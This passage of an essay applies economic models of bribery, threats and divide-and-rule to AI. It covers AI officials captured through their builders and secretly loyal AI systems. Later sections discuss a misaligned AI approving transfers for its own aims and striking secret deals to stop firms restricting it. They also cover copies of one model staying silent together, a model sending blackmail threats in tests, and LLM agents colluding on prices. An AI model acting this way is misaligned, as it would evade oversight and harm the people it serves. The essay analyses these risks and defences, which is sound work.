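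In the new model, doing the group a favour costs an official an amount *c*, which covers a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* if the official refuses. An official with a wage of *w* accepts when

*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*

The wage cancels out, which leaves *b* ≥ *c* − *p*.

If an official values honesty at 100, a group that makes no threats must pay him 100. If the group also threatens him with an expected loss of 70, a bribe of 30 is enough. The official ends up 70 worse off than if the group had never appeared, whether he refuses and risks the punishment or accepts 30 for giving up something he values at 100. So a bribed official can be one of the group's victims. In this version of the model, a pay rise doesn't make officials harder to corrupt, because the wage cancels out.

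Threats save the group money because it has to carry them out only against officials who refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that some officials can't accept, because someone is watching them or they are incorruptible, and that the group punishes them anyway. Suppose four in five officials can accept, and punishing one costs the group 40. The group then punishes one official for every four it bribes, which adds 10 to the cost of each favour. Each favour costs 40 in total, compared with 100 using bribes alone, so a contract worth 60 to the group becomes worth buying. Threats therefore draw in groups that would have gained too little from using bribes alone.

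Honest officials protect one another in this model. If only one in five could accept, the group would have to punish four officials for each favour, at a cost of 160, and would do better to rely mainly on bribes.

The model also weakens an argument that rent-seeking must be limited because interest groups spend so little on politics. In the model, small payments can buy large favours from officials under threat.

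### Who still wants the job

Threats also affect who seeks public office. Suppose a post pays 200, and people's pay in other jobs matches their ability. If groups only offer bribes, the post is still worth 200, because a bribe only just compensates the official for taking it. Anyone who can earn up to 200 elsewhere will apply. A threat of 70 lowers the value of the post to 130, so people who can earn more than that elsewhere stay away. Even a government that always picks the ablest applicant then gets someone with an ability of 130 instead of 200.

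The government could raise the salary to 270 to win back the better candidates. But where threats are violent, Dal Bó and colleagues think it may be cheaper to make them harder to carry out. They also find that cheaper bribery can lower the quality of officials, because it draws in new groups that also use threats.

Less able officials may make threats easier, for example by running a weak police force. Dal Bó and colleagues show that this feedback can create a tipping point. Suppose the tipping point is an ability of 80 and current officials have an ability of 60. Threats are then so easy to make that the post is worth only 50. The officials leave for better jobs, people with an ability of 50 replace them, and enforcement weakens again, until none is left. Above 80, ability and enforcement instead rise until they settle at a high level. A temporary crackdown that pushed a country past the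 tipping point could therefore have permanent effects, as in the economy of farmers and thieves. The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that any particular country is in one.

### Lawsuits, smears and killings

Groups can also frighten officials without violence, through lawsuits and smear campaigns. This complicates the question of whether officials should have legal immunity, because immunity protects honest officials from false charges but also lets corrupt ones avoid prosecution.

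Suppose an official earns 100, and taking a bribe would trouble his conscience as much as losing 60, while a false prosecution would hurt him as much as losing 50. If the courts catch only 10% of bribe-takers and dismiss only 10% of false cases, a group that threatens to prosecute him needs to pay a bribe of about 28. Full immunity raises the price to 60, because the group can no longer threaten him with prosecution. If the courts instead catch 60% of bribe-takers and dismiss 60% of false cases, immunity lowers the price from 250 to 60, because a guilty official no longer risks losing his salary and the bribe. Immunity therefore reduces capture where courts are unreliable and increases it where they work well.

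Argentina's central bank had trouble attracting distinguished professionals in 2002, when banks could easily sue their regulators. Two seats on its board were empty, and its president, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity partly because of the trouble with recruiting. Congress refused, and Blejer resigned.

The Colombian examples are more violent. In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of the 1,098 mayors in one region resign, threatening them with kidnapping and murder. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. According to figures from the International Commission of Jurists, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had also received death threats. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars rather than better pay.

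These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. The mayors' resignations fit the idea that a group needs few resources to frighten many officials, but we can't tell from them how much bribes shrank.

### Evidence from captured governments

*Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2003) gives some idea of how common capture is and what it does. It used a 1999 survey that asked managers of firms in the former Soviet bloc how far the sale of laws, decrees and court rulings affected their business. In many of the countries, the study found a "capture economy", in which politicians and officials sold advantages to firms. The first version of the study, from 2000, separated capture from influence that firms had without paying for it. Large, established firms with ties to the state tended to have such influence already, while newer firms turned to capture to compete.

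A survey like this measures what managers believe and are willing to admit, so it is better at comparing countries than at establishing who bought which law. Some captors were well known, however. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, quote Vladimir Putin telling Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that "you have yourselves formed this very state". Dal Bó and colleagues note that seven of Russia's eight largest industrial groups also had significant media interests in the 1990s. These groups could therefore damage a minister's reputation as well as offer money.

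*Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2019) looks for evidence of threats in Italian homicide records going back to 1887. Killings rose before elections in regions where organized crime was strong. Comparing these regions with those where it was weak helps to exclude causes that would raise violence all over Italy at election time, such as political anger, though it can't establish who ordered a particular killing. The paper also examines speeches by members of parliament elected in Sicily between 1945 and 2013. They spoke less about the mafia after more violent campaigns, which suggests that the violence influenced people who were never attacked themselves.

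*Organized Crime, Captured Politicians, and the Allocation of Public Resources* (Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco, 2022) examines what a mafia does once it has allies in office. Italy's national government can dismiss a local council that has colluded with the mafia, and the researchers used these dismissals to identify infiltrated councils. They then compared changes in those councils' budgets with changes in similar councils' budgets. For example, if construction spending rose by 10% in infiltrated councils and by 4% in similar ones, they would attribute the extra six percentage points to infiltration.

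Infiltrated councils spent more on construction and waste management, spent less on policing, and collected less revenue. Construction and waste contracts are an obvious way to pay a mafia's own companies. The lower spending on policing is more telling because it means the councils also funded less enforcement. But the study covers only infiltration that authorities discovered, and the most careful mafias may behave differently.

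### When institutions install AI

An AI system may already be inside a police force or ministry that a gang would have to infiltrate, because institutions are installing AI to assess tenders, check accounts, analyse police evidence and monitor other AI systems.

When AI does the enforcement, a gang can still bribe or threaten the people who build the system, write its instructions and decide when to update it. It can't easily bribe or threaten the system itself, which has no family to protect and no use for money. Suppose a ministry replaces 200 inspectors with one AI system maintained by five engineers. Bribing all the inspectors at 30 each would have cost 6,000. Offering each engineer 1,000 would cost 5,000, and far fewer people would know about the deal.

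The model of Dal Bó and colleagues supports this concern, because a group in the model becomes active only if an official controls enough to make bribes and threats worthwhile. An engineer who can change every decision in a ministry controls much more than an inspector who covers one district. But a government can protect and supervise five people more closely than 200, and it can require several of them to approve each change. Whether AI makes enforcement easier to capture therefore depends largely on how many people a gang would have to corrupt to change the system unnoticed.

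A misaligned AI could also do the taking itself. If it already approved payments or monitored other agents, it would have the kind of access that a gang needs bribes or threats to get. It could approve transfers that served its own aims. It would be even less likely to be caught if other AI agents stayed silent about what it did, but they might not cooperate.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought) discusses secret loyalties, another way to capture an AI official. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its official users but covertly advances someone else's interests. The head of an AI company, a rogue employee or a foreign government might build such a loyalty into a system during development. Ministries, police forces and armies could then install the system without knowing whom it served.

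This would amount to placing one's own people on a much larger scale. A police officer who secretly works for a gang wants regular payment, and may lose his nerve or inform on the gang. A secretly loyal AI would need no payment, and thousands of copies could take up posts at once. Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI systems could pass their loyalties on to the systems they help build. A misaligned AI might similarly make its successors loyal to its own aims.

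The argument mostly concerns AI more capable than the systems of 2025. Whoever installed a secret loyalty would also need to get it past colleagues, security staff and tests. The danger is greatest in a company where one person can change a model and no one else has the authority or the access to check it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet to oversee public procurement. Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

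Diella's actual work was more modest. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. A New York Times report republished by Alfapress credits it with eliminating an old system of bribes for documents and appointments, and says it would soon summarize tender applications and assess which bidder was best qualified. But in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

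By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that had built it, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs Albania's online platform for public services and government systems that process sensitive information. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) describes an investigation by SPAK, the special prosecution office against corruption and organized crime, into 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million in total. Prosecutors allege that senior officials helped a criminal group choose winners in advance, inflate tender values and direct millions of euros to companies linked to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. AKSHI awarded some of the contracts under procedures classified as state secrets, which would have made outside scrutiny harder.

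The alleged methods included both bribes and threats. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports accusations that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that members of the scheme kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and used death threats to try to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen tenders. In the model, the same official receives the bribe and the threat, but here the money allegedly went to officials and the threats to competitors. Threatening competitors also weakens enforcement, because a losing bidder is often best placed to notice a rigged tender and complain.

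These remain allegations. SPAK's first operation led to measures against eight people, including house arrest for AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged both officials and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. French authorities arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested.

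Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported on 3 November that Karçanaj, by then the former director, was still under investigation. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, and she could not leave the country.

If the allegations are true, a criminal group gained influence over the builder of an AI official that was supposed to be incorruptible. The group would not need to bribe or threaten the AI, because it could work through the people who maintain it. The government has said that outsiders will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but an audit offers little protection if the same agency controls the system and the records.

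There is no evidence that anyone used Diella in this way. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and the reported accusations concern contracts awarded by people. The case is therefore evidence that an AI system can be captured through its builder, but it is not evidence of an AI seeking power.

Albania's Constitutional Court heard a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers to the decrees behind Diella's appointment, and on 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges left the decrees in force. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the lawmakers lacked legal standing and that the court did not consider Diella a constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. The judges also held that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. They described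 Diella as a structure under the prime minister's responsibility, according to Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026). Legal power over tenders therefore still belongs to people, who can be bribed or threatened.

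## Disrupting opponents' coordination

A gang that has bribed the police still has to worry about its victims, who usually outnumber it and could often defeat it if they acted together. But a small group can rule a large one when each victim dares to resist only if enough others do.

### A hundred shops

Suppose a gang charges each of 100 shops $10 a month. It can punish only five shops a month, and it picks them at random from those that refuse to pay. Each punishment, such as a broken window, costs the shop $100. If *r* shops refuse, each has a 5/*r* chance of punishment, so its expected loss is $500/*r*. Refusing is therefore cheaper than paying only if more than 50 shops refuse.

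If every shop refuses to pay, each expects to lose $5, half the fee, but a shop that refuses alone is certain to lose $100. The shops can therefore settle into all refusing or all paying, and once they all pay, no shop gains by being the first to stop.

The gang can keep a shop paying just by convincing its owner that a protest might fail. Suppose a baker believes that either all the other shops will refuse to pay or none will. She does better by refusing only if she is about 95% sure that they all will, because she would lose so much by refusing alone.

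The number of shops the gang can punish matters even more.

| Shops the gang can punish | Refusers needed before refusing pays | Expected loss if all 100 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 10 | $1 |
| 5 | more than 50 | $5 |
| 9 | more than 90 | $9 |
| 10 | refusing never pays | $10 |
| 50 | refusing never pays | $50 |

Copying could raise an AI's capacity in this way. An AI agent that could disrupt one firm's computers each month might need only enough computing power to run more copies of itself in order to disrupt more firms, provided that the copies cooperated. In this example, going from five copies to ten would make refusal pointless.

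Better protection makes it easier for firms to refuse together. If good backups cut the damage from $100 to $40, only 21 firms would have to refuse, and the AI would need to be able to punish 25 firms before refusal stopped being worthwhile.

### How gangs keep victims apart

A gang can do better than punishing at random by announcing that it will always punish the refusers with the lowest street numbers. Shops 1 to 5 would be certain to be punished if they refused, so they pay. Shops 6 to 10 are then next in line, so they pay too, and the same reasoning continues down the street to number 100. Punishing a few well-chosen people can have a similar effect, as with the Colombian mayors who resigned under threat from the FARC.

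Gangs also impose silence. In their letter, the youths in Marseille threatened anyone who went to the police. Silence protects the gang from prosecution, and it also stops victims from finding out how many others would resist.

A gang can break a protest by offering favours to the few people the protest can't do without. If 55 shops refuse to pay the $10 monthly fee, each expects to lose about $9.10, so the protest holds. If the gang secretly waives the fee for six of them, 49 refusers remain and each expects to lose about $10.20. Refusing now costs more than paying, and the gang has given up only $60 a month to keep $940.

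Spreading a false rumour takes even less effort. A collector can tell each baker that the neighbours have already paid, and bakers who are afraid to talk to one another can't check.

### Divide and rule

Rulers can use promises in a similar way. Citizens could remove kleptocrats, rulers who take their citizens' wealth for themselves, by cooperating. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) argue that these rulers stay in power by promising to reward whichever group stays loyal when another rebels.

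Suppose farmers and merchants each pay a king $40 million a year, and he falls only if both groups rebel. The merchants value each year's money at 0.8 times the previous year's, so never paying the tax again is worth 40 / (1 − 0.8), or $200 million, to them. When the farmers propose a revolt, the king offers to cancel the merchants' tax for this year and pay them a reward if they stay loyal. The cancelled tax is worth $40 million, so the reward must be at least $160 million. He can afford it if he can seize $80 million from the farmers and has $100 million from a copper mine.

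The farmers can see that the merchants would accept the king's reward, so they never propose the revolt. The king promises the farmers the same reward in case the merchants rebel. He keeps taxing both groups and never has to pay either one.

Without the mine he would have only $80 million to offer, and the revolt would succeed. But if the merchants were more short-sighted and valued each year only half as much as the year before, a reward of $40 million would be enough. Divide-and-rule therefore suits a ruler who has his own source of money and subjects who need relief soon. The merchants must also believe his offer. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the strategy's success partly to weak institutions. A parliament or court that could stop the king from seizing the farmers' money would leave him much less to offer.

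### Persuading people one at a time

AI could make several of these methods cheaper, and the best measurements so far are of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

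The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This would help an AI that spread rumours about who had given in.

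Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a decline would make it harder for an AI to build lasting loyalty, but not to break up a protest planned for next week.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that chatbots moved opinion more than the human comparison condition did, by 0.203 scale points versus 0.135. But participants in such studies have agreed to a conversation, and in ordinary life an AI would first have to get people to listen.

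*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use. The study recruited American voters to use a chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

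The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden instructions had few opportunities to influence users because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among those who received the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

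If shopkeepers responded as these voters did, an open conversation with each would cut the number of refusers from 55 to 34 and end the protest, while hidden persuasion would cut it only to 54. This is only an illustration, because the experiments measured opinions about policy, whereas a shopkeeper's decision depends on what she expects her neighbours to do. The hidden instructions were also deliberately mild. A determined manipulator could push harder, but that makes the persuasion easier to notice, and victims who compare messages might then realize that someone is trying to divide them.

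### Fake crowds and forged messages

An AI could also change what people believe about their neighbours by posing as them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look like the majority's, tell each community a different story to keep them apart, or harass critics until they withdraw from public life.

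Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible and depend partly on how online platforms respond. Past human-run campaigns give some reason for doubt. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes many of the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back.

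Some experimental evidence suggests that AI participants can stop a group from agreeing, even when nobody has asked them to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly paired participants at random to describe the same abstract shape. After each of 40 rounds, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The researchers then measured how far the whole group had converged.

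| AI agents' share of the group | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

When agents made up the smallest share of the group, they tended to adapt to the people. In the middle range, neither side gave way enough for the group to agree. At 75%, the group agreed again, but mostly on the agents' terms. When agents made up a third of the group, instructing them to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6%.

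Describing a shape is much less serious than deciding whether to defy a gang, and the people describing shapes had no reason to suspect an enemy. The share of a group that an AI could control also matters. An AI could easily supply a third of the accounts in an online forum, but it couldn't pass off 50 invented shops as members of a street association whose shop owners know one another.

Public consultations are more exposed, because officials rarely know the people who write to them. In June 2025, air-quality regulators in Southern California considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates want officials to investigate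 whether much of the opposition was fake.

If two members had voted the other way, the rules would have passed. But nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote, and some may have come from people who really opposed the rules. In any case, people ran the campaign, using AI as a tool. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still lists the effect of swarms on perceived consensus as a question for future research, so the most important step in the argument has not been measured.

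Impersonation needs fewer fake accounts. An AI that copied the voice of the shopkeepers' chairwoman could phone each member the night before a protest and say she had decided to pay. The members could expose the fake by calling her back, but they would have to think of it before the protest. None of the experiments above tested whether forged messages can break up an agreement.

Exposing the manipulation may not end the damage. Schroeder and colleagues note that some manipulators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion, and that people can discredit real opponents by accusing them of being bots. Once the shopkeepers learn that one call was fake, they have reason to doubt later calls that are real.

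### Separate deals

An AI that needed several firms or governments to leave it alone could bargain with each one privately. Suppose three firms use the same AI system, and restricting it would cost each firm $20 million in lost work. If all three restrict it, each avoids a later loss of $50 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If even one refuses, the AI keeps operating at that firm and the restrictions achieve nothing. The AI therefore only has to offer one firm slightly more than $30 million to defeat a plan worth $90 million to all three combined.

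The other two firms would gain $60 million between them from the plan, so they could outbid the AI if they knew about its offer. The AI therefore benefits from secrecy. It could negotiate with all three firms at once and know every offer, while each firm knew only its own.

The evidence for this danger consists of arguments, not measurements. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, imagines powerful organizations using AI to make strategic deals that give others what they want in exchange for not interfering. She also expects that high returns on capital could buy off many of today's elites, and that powerful people could use AI to obscure the truth so the public can't organize a response. Hadshar is mostly concerned with people who control AI, but a misaligned AI with money or valuable skills could make similar offers.

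*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* applies the idea to an AI that can't yet seize power directly. The AI would offer its most devoted followers a kind of religion and the middle class a practical partnership, and it would tell the upper class that resistance is hopeless. Like the gang's message to the baker, the message to the upper class works by lowering each person's estimate of how many others will resist. The AI would also tie institutions' interests to its own survival. The author calls the scenario very uncertain, and it requires AI to stay at a middling level of ability for a long time.

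### When defenders can't agree

Defenders can fail to coordinate even when nobody is trying to divide them. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

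Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They claim that the leaders broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

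Competition makes slowing down alone the hardest option, because a company that does so may lose customers to its rivals, much as a shop that alone refuses to pay extortionists gets all the punishment. An antitrust exemption would help, and Amodei had asked for a narrow one covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could begin without one. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the most powerful companies an exemption, because they might use it to stifle competition.

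Hawley's worry is reasonable because the rules that hinder a joint slowdown also protect customers from price cartels, and outsiders may struggle to tell a safety agreement from a profitable excuse to compete less. The lawsuit shows that defenders may face legal risks simply for agreeing in public, though it doesn't establish that the companies did anything illegal. An AI that wanted to stop defenders from coordinating could exploit those risks, for example by helping to draft complaints.

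### AI on the defenders' side

Many of the same abilities can help defenders. Hadshar recommends AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and wants legislators, courts and journalists to have access to the best systems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents. In the experiment with abstract shapes, there was also more agreement when only one participant in eight was an AI, so a few well-designed agents might help a group reach a decision.

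Defenders also have an advantage against hidden persuasion because it has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask chatbots the same questions over time and check whether the answers become more political. Defenders have a harder time responding with swarms of their own. Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning groups can't ethically use deception and impersonation, and that online platforms often reward outrage over careful argument.

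AI could be more useful in helping people make commitments. In the shop example, an AI could collect confidential pledges to refuse the fee and activate them only after 60 shops had signed. Each shop would then expect to lose about $8.30, less than the fee, and none would have to go first. If the members also shared the cost of any damage, each would pay the same $8.30 whichever shops the gang attacked, so the gang could no longer break the protest by threatening the lowest street numbers. Shopkeepers can organize without AI, as Sicily's Addiopizzo movement did, but software could speed this up and keep the names secret until enough people had joined.

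Neither method works if the gang can punish 50 shops, because each shop would expect to lose $50 even if all 100 refused. The pledge would also be vulnerable to fake signatures. If 30 of the 60 signatures came from invented shops, the 30 real ones would each expect to lose about $16.70 and would probably be slower to sign the next pledge. The organizers would have to check that every signature came from a real shop without revealing to the gang who had signed.

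## How a criminal group holds together, and whether AI agents could

A gang that tries to keep its victims from uniting also has to keep its own members together. If one member pockets the month's collections, the others can't sue him, because no court will enforce an agreement to share the proceeds of extortion. Any member can also go to the police, and may gain by doing so while the others lose. A single AI agent has no partners and so avoids these problems, but a group of agents that tried to take power together might face them.

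### Initiation, kinship and written rules

Many groups make joining expensive. Suppose a recruit must first do years of risky, badly paid work that costs him $200,000, and membership then brings him an extra $50,000 a year. He gains $300,000 overall if he stays a member for ten years, but loses $100,000 if he joins only to sell the group's secrets to the police for $100,000. Some gangs also make a recruit commit a serious crime in front of other members. He then can't inform on them without exposing himself, unless the police agree to overlook what he did.

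Kinship works in a similar way. A man who informs on his brother may lose his family as well as his income, and relatives have had years to judge one another's character. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, builds its clans around blood families. But a family has a limited number of sons, and other mafias recruit more widely. According to Thompson's *Cosa Nostra Courts* (2022), members of an American Cosa Nostra "family" often had only loose ties of blood or marriage, or none.

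Other groups write down their rules. In *Criminal Constitutions* (2010), Peter Leeson and David Skarbek examined the codes of eighteenth-century Caribbean pirates and of La Nuestra Familia, a Californian prison gang. They argue that a written code sets out what members and the group owe each other, forbids acts that benefit one member but do more harm to the rest, and helps members learn of violations and agree on the punishment.

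Writing the rules down also creates evidence. This mattered less to pirates, who worked beyond the reach of the police. The Cosa Nostra, surrounded by police and curious neighbours, forbade written agreements.

### Courts inside the Cosa Nostra

Thompson, drawing on declassified FBI files from 1959 to 1977, treats the Cosa Nostra's low profile as the group's most valuable asset, because members could plan crimes more safely when nobody was looking for them. But since all members shared the benefit, each had too little reason to protect that low profile. Suppose a family has 200 members, and a public killing leads to an investigation that costs each of them $1,000. A member who kills a rival to settle a $20,000 dispute nets $19,000, while the other 199 lose $199,000 between them.

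The Cosa Nostra usually murdered members who broke *omertà*, its oath of silence. But a member could keep the oath and still attract the police by fighting, so the group had unwritten rules against internal violence and courts to settle disputes. Families gave the judges a financial interest in their members' affairs, so a judge who ruined a good earner would lose money too. After a short, bloody war in 1931, the families created the Commission, which heard appeals and settled disputes between families. The courts' rulings were backed by the threat of violence.

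Joseph Bonanno, who led a New York family for over thirty years, wrote that business disputes there rarely turned violent, though a boss has an obvious reason to say so. Much of the other evidence comes from informants who were members or close associates. Their accounts are unusually detailed, but they also show that *omertà* had not kept them silent. Thompson takes the group's long survival partly as a sign that its courts worked, though its alliances with political machines and unions probably helped too.

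### Why illegal firms stay small

Even a group with good rules becomes easier to expose as it grows. Peter Reuter studied bookmaking, illegal lotteries and loansharking in New York for *Disorganized Crime* (1983) and found mostly small businesses rather than one large monopoly. Every new employee is another person who could testify against the owner. An illegal firm also struggles to raise money from outsiders, because it can't show them reliable accounts or give them a contract a court would enforce.

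The Cosa Nostra fits this pattern better than its reputation suggests, because its large organization rested on many small businesses. Thompson describes a family as a cartel rather than a firm. The boss paid no salaries. Ordinary members worked in crews of 8 to 20 men, ran their own rackets and passed part of the proceeds upwards.

The larger a group is, the harder it is to keep its secrets. If each member independently has a 0.1% chance of informing, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* informs is 0.999ⁿ. A crew of 20 has a 98% chance of staying silent, while a group of 1,200 has only about a 30% chance. If the members face the same choice every month, the crew has a 79% chance of lasting a year without an informer, and the larger group has less than one chance in a million.

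Groups can reduce the damage by limiting what each member knows. If the 1,200 work in 60 crews that know nothing of one another, a single informer exposes 20 people instead of 1,200. But the crews then find it harder to work together, and the few people who link them can still expose many others.

### Copies of one model

The calculation assumes that knowing one member's decision doesn't help predict another's. This is doubtful for people, who have fears and friends in common, and much more doubtful for AI agents that run the same model. The table varies only how closely the agents' decisions are linked, while each of the 1,200 agents keeps the same 0.1% chance of informing on average.

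| How the agents' decisions are connected | Chance that nobody informs |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 30% |
| They share a model that has a 90% chance of never informing, and otherwise informs 1% of the time | 90% |
| They all make the same decision | 99.9% |

In the last row, either all 1,200 agents stay silent or all of them report. The average number of informers is 1.2 in every row, but defenders need only one. In the rare case when everyone reports, the other 1,199 informers add little, and in all other cases defenders have no informer.

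The middle row is probably the most realistic for copies of one model. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, every run began with the same situation, and GPT-4.1 sent the threat in most runs but not all. Copies therefore share a tendency but don't always act alike, and they differ more when they have different instructions and have read different messages.

A shared tendency could partly replace initiation and kinship, since an agent may be able to predict a copy of itself better than a gangster can predict a relative. But the agent would first have to know that its partner was a copy. Punishment might work less well, because a mafia's usual penalty is death, and an agent may not care about being shut down. Refusing to talk would also protect agents less than it protects gangsters if investigators check the records of what the agents wrote, which they can often do.

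### Collusion over prices

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the word collusion for undesired cooperation between autonomous agents. Most of the experiments concern prices. A price cartel has much in common with a gang, because its members can't go to court if one cheats, and each can gain by secretly undercutting the others.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and write notes to themselves, but they couldn't talk to each other. Their instructions told them to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, running the experiment 21 times with each. Both led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither agent could gain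 in a single round by changing only its own price. The set that repeated the importance of profit brought the agents' combined profit close to that of a monopoly.

The prospect of retaliation seems to have been part of the reason. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war, the agent set a higher price. Two sellers who expect undercutting to start a price war can therefore keep cooperating without a court or an oath. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5.2.

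In later experiments, this cooperation broke down easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
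| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The drop between three sellers and five resembles Reuter's finding about size, but larger groups in the experiment failed because the sellers couldn't coordinate their prices, not because anyone could inform on the others. Differences between agents didn't always help buyers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger version of the model with a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger one's lead, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

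Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how firms use them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that chose a price every round and saw all of their rival's past prices could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and occasionally revised their pricing plan. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. Thieves similarly find it easier to trust a partner whose takings they can count. But the two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices.

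These sellers were not necessarily conspirators. Campedelli distinguishes deviant behaviour by AI agents, which breaks expectations, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule, and criminal behaviour, which breaks criminal law. His example of deviance is two agents that distort prices without doing anything explicitly illegal. He also asks whether machines will simply mimic humans. These sellers may partly do so, since Keppo and colleagues point out that the training data of language models includes textbook accounts of competition. The agents in these experiments had no police to hide from, so the results are evidence about cooperation rather than secrecy.

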